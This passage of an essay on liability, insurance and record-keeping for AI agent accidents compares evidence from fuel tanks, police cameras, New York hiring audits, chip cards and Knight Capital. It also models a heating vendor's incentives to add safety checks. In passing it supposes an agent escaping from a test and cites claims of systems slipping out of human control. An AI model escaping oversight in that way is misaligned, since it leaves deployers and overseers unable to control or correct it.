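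It is too early to know whether any of this prevents accidents with AI agents, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. In the most encouraging study, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that leaks from underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced them. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that more car insurance led to more road deaths, as did laws that reduced drivers' liability. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

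Insuring AI agents seems closer to cyber insurance than to insuring fuel tanks. An insurer can look up a tank's age and has decades of data on leaks, whereas a vendor can replace its agent's model overnight, and there are few past claims involving agents. Insurers could still price a few visible features, such as whether an agent can delete backups or close valves without a check.

### The deployer, the developer, everyone or a fund

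The deployer should arguably pay first because it decides whether to use an agent and for what. It also knows its own systems, keeps the savings, and is usually the only company the victims can name. But it can't retrain the model, and standard contracts give it little chance of recovering its money from the companies that can. Many deployers are also small. If they can't pay for a serious accident, making them liable won't compensate the victims or protect people from future accidents.

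A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers, learns from failures at all of them, and generally has more money. These are strong reasons to hold the developer liable when the model itself misbehaves, as when an agent escapes from a test, and some proposed statutes would make that liability strict. The case is weaker for the frozen pipes. If the developer had to pay for every careless use of its model, the heating company would have less reason to buy a thermometer, and the developer would raise its prices for careful customers too or forbid anyone to connect the model to machinery.

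Shared liability fits the way these accidents happen, since the vendor and the heating company each have only part of the relevant knowledge. It also protects victims if each firm owes them the full amount. But it weakens each firm's incentive to prevent accidents, and arguing over shares can cost more than the loss itself when the claim is small. American nuclear operators share liability in an unusual way. Each carries its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all of them contribute up to a limit set by law. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar pool for the developers of the most advanced models might give them a reason to watch one another, although the public would still bear any losses above the limit.

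Compensation funds can pay people quickly without anyone proving fault, and they can help when nobody knows whose agent did the damage. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries through such a fund since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. But everyone pays the same rate, however safe the product. The fuel tank fund that Yin and colleagues studied had the same weakness, because it paid for leaks without charging more for leaky tanks. A fund for AI accidents could charge more for agents with dangerous permissions, or recover its money from a firm that skipped an obvious check. It would then need almost as much information about each agent as an insurer does.

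## Do traceability requirements make designs safer?

Courts, insurers and compensation funds would find it easier to make the right company pay if AI agents left good records. Supporters of traceability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards which component did what, on whose authority and with what input) often also argue that a company will build a safer product if it expects investigators to find its mistakes. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on vehicle fleets, police officers, employers and shops, but nearly all of that evidence is about people who use a system rather than people who design one.

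### When does the vendor buy the check?

Records make investigators more likely to trace a harm to the party that could have prevented it. That party then expects to pay more for its accidents, so it has a stronger reason to prevent them.

The heating vendor can spend 3,000 euros a year on a plausibility check that averts 16,000 euros of expected harm. Suppose the vendor must pay for the whole loss, but only if investigators trace the burst pipes to its agent. If *t* is the chance that they succeed, the check saves the vendor *t* × 16,000 euros a year, which exceeds its cost only if *t* is above 18.75%. A logging rule that raised *t* from 10% to 60% would raise this saving from 1,600 euros to 9,600. That would lead the vendor to install the check, cutting the expected harm from 20,000 euros a year to 4,000.

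These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a vendor that had the check would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, so the threshold would be slightly lower, at 15%.

Better records change this decision only if they move the chance across the threshold. Raising it from 20% to 90% would help the tenants get their money, but the vendor would have bought the check anyway because the chance was already above the threshold at 20%. The increase might matter only for a more expensive precaution. If the same check cost 12,000 euros a year, the vendor would want it only if the chance were above 75%.

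Better records also do little to make designs safer if the vendor can't pay damages. Under strict liability, if harm is certain to be traced to the vendor, the vendor needs assets above 375,000 euros before the check pays for itself. If the chance of tracing is 60%, it needs more than 625,000 euros.

In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell wrote that courts could also correct for a low chance of tracing by multiplying the damages. If only one accident in ten is traced to the vendor, a court could charge the vendor ten times the harm. For the burst pipes that would be 20 million euros, which would bankrupt most small software firms. Better tracing can create the same incentive with much smaller payments.

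Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, applied a formal version of the argument to food. In their model of farms, marketing firms and consumers, either the farms or the marketers can make food unsafe. Better traceability raises the liability costs that both expect, so they supply safer food. Safety falls as the number of farms and marketers grows. Weak tracing from consumers to marketers also reduces the farms' incentive to be careful, because a complaint that never reaches the marketer can't be passed on to the farm.

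An execution chain has the same structure. Suppose the tenants can trace the harm to the heating company nine times in ten, and the heating company can then show half the time that the vendor's agent was at fault. The harm then has a 45% chance of being traced to the vendor. If the vendor can pass half of those cases on to the developer, the developer's chance is 22.5%. Each further link weakens the incentive to prevent harm, so the developer, at the start of the chain, has the weakest incentive.

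The model assumes that any increase in traceability comes from outside the firms, for instance from a regulator or a new technology. That is a strong assumption for AI agents, because the companies that might be liable also write and store the logs and decide when to delete them.

### Why a company might keep poor records

The heating vendor would rather not keep logs that could identify it. Without logs, an accident has a 10% chance of being traced to the vendor, so it skips the check and expects to pay 2,000 euros a year in damages. With logs, the chance rises to 60%, so it pays 3,000 euros for the check and expects to pay another 2,400 in damages, a total of 5,400. The logs therefore cost the vendor 3,400 euros a year, plus storage. But they lower the combined cost of accidents and precautions from 20,000 euros to 7,000, so everyone else gains far more than the vendor loses.

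The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service noticed a similar reluctance among food companies, very few of which advertise their food as safer than their rivals'. A specific guarantee could expose a company to more liability, and even the most careful producer can have an outbreak.

A company required to keep records may keep useless ones and still look diligent to a regulator who checks only their volume. The heating vendor, for example, could store millions of lines of sensor data but leave out the one setting that switched off approval for valve commands.

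Records can make a design less safe if they lead people to blame the wrong person. A log would show the alert that the on-call engineer didn't answer, but not the vendor's decision a year earlier to leave out a temperature check. Suppose that without a log, the tenants had a 30% chance of proving their case against the vendor, which was high enough to make the check worth buying for the vendor. If the vendor can use the log to blame the engineer, and the tenants' chance falls to 10%, the vendor will drop the check.

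But engineers can learn from records even if nobody sues. Uber used the data from the Tempe crash to test its rewritten braking software. A heating vendor that stored its agent's inputs might notice risky recommendations in October, before the first frost. The same records, however, are useful to the other side's lawyers if someone does sue. For transport accidents, Congress partly addressed this by barring the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still come out in court. No similar rule protects a software company that investigates its own agent.

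### Recording drivers and police officers

The most encouraging trial, from the Netherlands, is reported in *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000). The researchers followed 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders, and matched each fleet that had recorders with at least one similar fleet that didn't. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years, and the researchers estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%.

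The effect varied with the type of transport and with how safe the fleet had been before. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents*, a summary of the trial, reports that accident damage costs also improved in the one fleet that knew its own costs. Since the researchers matched the fleets rather than assigning recorders at random, some of the difference may come from managers who already cared more about safety. In any case, nobody redesigned the vehicles. The drivers changed, knowing that someone could confront them with a record of how they drove.

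Data recorders can also hold evidence of a designer's mistake, but it helps only if someone uses it. The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of position while driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Recorders in several crashed cars showed the ignition in the wrong position. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. The company's records therefore didn't distinguish the old switch from the new one, and GM's investigators could not explain why later cars rarely failed. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family compared the switches and found the difference. GM began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. Changing the part number would have been an easy way to make the switch traceable, and it might have helped investigators find the fault years earlier.

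Police body cameras produce a much fuller record than a vehicle recorder, and a trial in Washington, DC tested them more rigorously. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe how they randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to work without one, within each police district and several special units. The officers mostly followed their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

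The cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force or how often civilians complained. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87, so the data are consistent with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which could also be chance.

One possible explanation is that working beside colleagues with cameras made the officers without them behave better too. About a third of calls involved both kinds of officer. But Yokum and colleagues looked for a general improvement after the cameras arrived and found none. They also considered whether bystanders' phones had already produced any effect a camera could have, but the officers' cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are around.

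Another explanation is that an officer whose misconduct is on video may still lose very little. The trial did not test this, but it fits the economics of tracing. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in 2014 that American governments paid 99.98% of the money that people recovered in civil rights lawsuits against the police. A driver whose employer reviews the recorder has more to lose. If this explanation is right, making misconduct more likely to be traced won't help much when someone else pays the damages.

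### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The main number in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

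Four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people, and each employer judges for itself whether it does so. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation described by the term "null compliance".

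Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for a single continuous violation is $547,500 a year, but a published audit with low ratios could help an applicant win a discrimination suit worth more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published in the first months were below 0.8. One employer posted a report with low ratios and then took it down.

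Later audits look less favorable but no more reliable. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and occasionally these applicants far outnumbered those the audit counted. One auditor had no real scores and generated them with a random number function. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the previous year's.

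New York City officials did little to check whether employers were following the city's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. The city has agreed to most of the changes the state recommended.

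It is unclear whether the law made the software fairer. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but the reports often gave no version number, so they could not tell whether a vendor had changed its tool or an employer had used different data. Vendors write most of this software, but the law puts no duties on them and affects them only through their customers.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some of those customers stopped using automated tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Another employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. These employers resemble the firm in Shavell's model that leaves the heating agent off in winter. Their choice may protect applicants, unless the people who replace the software are more biased, but it doesn't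 improve the software.

### Who pays for a forged card

American card companies got a much faster response in 2015 by changing who pays. Chip cards generate a new code for each purchase, which makes them very hard to copy, but they work only if the shop's terminal can read the chip. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. Under the new rules, the shop pays if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has no terminal for it. If both sides have the technology, or neither does, the bank still pays. (Petrol stations had until October 2020.)

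Shops and banks then bought the equipment. According to Visa (2019), its chip cards were accepted at 392,000 American shops and other locations in September 2015 and more than 3.7 million in June 2019. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that chip payments made up less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card spending in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022. Other pressures, such as demand from customers who travelled abroad, may have contributed.

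How much fraud this prevented is less clear. Visa says losses from counterfeit cards fell by 62% across all shops between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at shops that had upgraded. Hayashi's figures cover debit cards and run to 2021.

| Fraud per 100 dollars spent in shops by debit card | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
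| Counterfeit cards, smaller networks that traditionally use PINs | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 1.6 cents | not given | 4.5 cents |

By 2021, the reduction in counterfeit fraud on the biggest networks had disappeared. Criminals had found that a terminal might read the magnetic stripe on a forged card if they deliberately damaged the chip. Fraud with stolen cards nearly tripled. Many countries require a PIN with the chip, but the big American networks asked for a signature and dropped that requirement in 2018. Shops bought the one safeguard that the liability rule gave them a reason to buy.

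In many other countries, criminals moved to online fraud once chip cards had made fraud in shops harder. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in online fraud in America immediately after 2015, only a gradual rise that had begun years earlier. One reason may be that fraud in shops was still easy enough.

Applying the new rule didn't require a log. A terminal either reads chips or it doesn't, so the chance of identifying the party without the safeguard was close to 100%. A similar rule for the heating network might make whoever omitted a frost check pay for burst pipes. But the card rule relied on an existing standard safeguard, and many dangers from AI agents don't have one. The card rule also influenced shops and banks, which installed a technology that others had designed long before.

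### What records could not do for Knight Capital

Financial regulators have gone further and required the safeguard itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. A broker with direct access to a stock exchange must have automatic controls that block an order before it goes out if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

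Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC later reconstructed what happened:

1. A technician copied new trading software to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one.
2. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on.
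3. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that earlier ones had already gone through. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
4. Staff guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then made the same mistake.

Before trading began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as warnings. Knight therefore had a record of the fault in time to prevent the loss. It also had an incentive to do so, because it ran its own software, traded on its own account and was bound to pay for the mistake itself. The chance that the loss would be traced to it was effectively 100%. The calculation for the heating vendor assumes that a firm knows what its precautions are worth. Knight evidently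 didn't, and its investors had to rescue it within days.

An automatic stop tied to a limit on Knight's total position would have limited the loss even if nobody read the emails. The SEC's market access rule already required controls of this kind, but the rule alone didn't prevent the loss either. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Companies can also install controls for show. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch 12.5 million dollars for ineffective limits. For one stock that usually traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set the limit at 5 million shares per order. But an effective limit can stop much of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell 58 million dollars of shares and entered an order for 444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked 255 billion of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after about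 1.4 billion had sold. The system had first shown a pop-up list of warnings, but the trader was able to dismiss it without reading them all.

In the burst-pipe case, a frost cut-out would be the equivalent of a trading limit. It works whether or not the vendor expects a lawsuit. But a regulator can require it only after someone has thought of the danger. Records are more useful for failures that nobody foresaw, and they can show the regulator which control to require next.

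### Three ways to write a logging rule for AI

Nobody can yet measure how the EU AI Act's logging duties affect the design of high-risk systems, because those duties don't start until December 2027. Technical proposals mostly address other questions. Lin and colleagues, for example, evaluated their identity system for agents on security, speed and practicality. They did not test whether developers would build better agents if they expected investigators to identify those agents.

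Two anecdotes bear on this question. According to Brinsa, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. If he is right, records sometimes help assign blame to a company that had tried to avoid it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway, whose part in the accident was easy to trace, changed its design by extending its 48-hour delay to direct commands. But Railway may have worried more about bad publicity than about a lawsuit.

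Without better evidence, the heating calculation can at least show how three possible rules differ. The first would require the vendor to keep logs that only it can read. The second would require it to disclose whatever logs it has to the tenants. Under the third, a court would presume that the vendor was responsible if it couldn't produce adequate logs. The chances of tracing below are invented, and the costs exclude storage.

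| Rule | What the vendor does about logs | Chance that it pays | Does it buy the check? | Its yearly cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging alone | Keeps them to itself | 10% | No | 2,000 |
| Logging with disclosure | Keeps good logs | 60% | Yes | 5,400 |
| Logging with disclosure | Keeps poor logs | 10% | No | 2,000 |
| Logging with a presumption | Keeps good logs | 60% | Yes | 5,400 |
| Logging with a presumption | Keeps poor logs | 90% | Yes | 6,600 |

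Logging alone helps only if the vendor's own engineers read the logs and act on them, and Knight's staff did not act on the emails their system sent. Disclosure would help the tenants if the logs were good, but it also makes poor logs 3,400 euros a year cheaper for the vendor, so somebody has to check the logs' quality. New York's experience suggests that a city agency will not do this well if it doesn't collect reports centrally.

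A presumption reverses the vendor's preference, because good logs now save the vendor 1,200 euros a year, and it will keep them as long as they cost less than that. A presumption can make the agent safer even if it doesn't lead the vendor to keep good logs. If the presumption were easier to rebut, so that a vendor with poor logs paid in only 40% of cases, the vendor would go back to keeping poor logs, which would cost it 4,600 euros a year. But it would still buy the check, because 40% is well above the threshold.

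The card companies' rule is the closest real precedent, since it put the loss on whoever lacked the safeguard, and shops responded within a few years. It also shows what to expect from a badly chosen test. If a court asks only whether the vendor has logs, vendors will store logs whether or not they help trace a decision. The court would have to ask for particular records, such as the inputs to each valve command and the approval settings in force that night.

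A presumption can also be unfair to a vendor with poor logs, which might have to pay for an accident that was caused by the heating company's faulty sensors and that the vendor couldn't have prevented. That seems acceptable if the vendor could have kept the evidence cheaply and chose not to. It is harder to justify against a volunteer programmer or a tiny firm, and it wouldn't change the behavior of a firm with no money to pay damages. The heating company should face the same presumption for its valve controller's records, because otherwise it would benefit from losing them.

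Current law does some of this but leaves a large gap. In the EU, the vendor of an agent outside the high-risk list can usually keep few logs without courts presuming anything against it because of the missing ones. American federal courts are even less ready to draw conclusions from missing data. Since 2015, a judge may tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A vendor that deletes its logs every 30 days to save money, before anyone has threatened to sue, will usually face no sanction.
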